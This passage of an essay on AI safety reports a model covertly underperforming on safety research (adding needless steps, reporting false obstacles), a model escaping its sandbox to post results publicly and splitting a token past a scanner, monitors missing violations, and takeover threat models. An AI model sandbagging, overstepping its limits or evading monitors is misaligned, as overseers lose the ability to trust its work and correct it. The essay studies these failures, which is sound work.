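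The evidence on the other side is more worrying for alignment-critical work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poorly on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the results of a test in which the researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions that first drew attention, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

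This does not show that Astra deliberately sabotaged the work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show the gap. Whatever the cause, the effect on a safety project would be much the same. A researcher who gave Astra only safety tasks would have seen mediocre work and had nothing to compare it with. Matched tasks provided that comparison and exposed the problem, as a reference calculation exposes a bug in training code.

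AI reviewers may also share the weaknesses of the AI systems they check. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought, possibly because the reasoning made bad actions look justified. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, and in other studies reading the reasoning helped. The institute warns that models from one family may have the same blind spots. Sagan's concern about backups that fail together therefore applies to a company that uses one model to write its code and a closely related model to review it.

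Handing engineering work to AI probably reduces faults that a clear rule can catch, such as reasoning in a grader's input, if somebody remembers to write the rule. Handing over open-ended safety research, where nobody knows what a good result would look like, may increase faults. A developer can measure some of this by planting faults in both kinds of work and recording how many its AI reviewers find.

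### The first failure that nobody can undo

All these promises except the first assume that people will still be able to act after something has gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this will stop being true once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone if its alignment fails. Developers would then have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody would be left to make a second. People often call this the "first critical try" argument.

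One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976. Its engineers could not repair it in person, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth, so the engineers could not send a correction. A training fault that taught a model to hide its aims would be similar, because it would damage the monitoring that developers rely on to notice such faults.

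Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that some failures would be final. But he objected to an earlier version of the argument because Yudkowsky often treated "you have to succeed on the first critical try" as if it meant "you can't learn anything from the tries before it." Christiano expects developers to learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and ordinary trial and error. Others add that models will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some failures to study.

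Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this. The question is whether the lessons will be sufficient. France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, then lost the next war within weeks to an attack through the Ardennes. Every safe experiment involves a system that could not have taken over anyway, and a capable system may know that. Its good behavior in the experiment therefore reveals little about what it would do if it could take over. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model, assuming its developers can't rule out that it could deliberately fail capability tests or undermine monitoring. A clean test result is weaker evidence for such a model than for a compiler.

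The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example of learning from failure. The company gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reads whole sessions, and restored limited access. In replays of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

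We would expect this if Christiano's view is right, but the conditions were favorable. In another incident, the same model split up a password-like token to get it past a scanner, and openly wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI would have learned less from a model that concealed its reasons. Even the GitHub post could not be fully undone. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

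thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, objects that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb." The patches remove the failures people can see and may leave the ones they can't. That is a real danger, and it resembles the workaround that hid Claude's compiler bug. But it depends on how developers make the patch. If they train the model until the monitor stops complaining, they may only have taught it to avoid the monitor. If they close the hole in the sandbox, they have made the system safer whatever the model has learned.

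### Abandon, restrict, or loosen the coupling

If Yudkowsky is right, an AI system far more capable than people belongs with the technologies Perrow wanted to abandon, at least until somebody understands alignment much better. Perrow put only technologies with cheap alternatives in that class. Less capable AI already exists as an alternative, but it is debatable whether doing without the stronger systems would be cheap. According to InfoCom, OpenAI believes governments have a growing interest in the strongest systems because of national security and competition.

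If Christiano is right, restriction and looser coupling make more sense, because each pause or limited release gives developers a chance to find a fault while they can still correct it. OpenAI now describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, models get no live internet access. These measures add slack of the kind Perrow recommended, and independent assessors, who share fewer of the company's assumptions and incentives, add another check.

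Under Yudkowsky's view, those measures can still help, but the pause and the independent check must both come before the critical system exists. Once a system can prevent people from stopping it, there is no slack left. The assessors would also have to judge a kind of system that nobody has tested under the conditions that matter. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's September guidelines, even if fully carried out, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

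By December, OpenAI was proposing something closer to restriction. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before any model crosses one. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it far surpassed human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

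The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them on internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.
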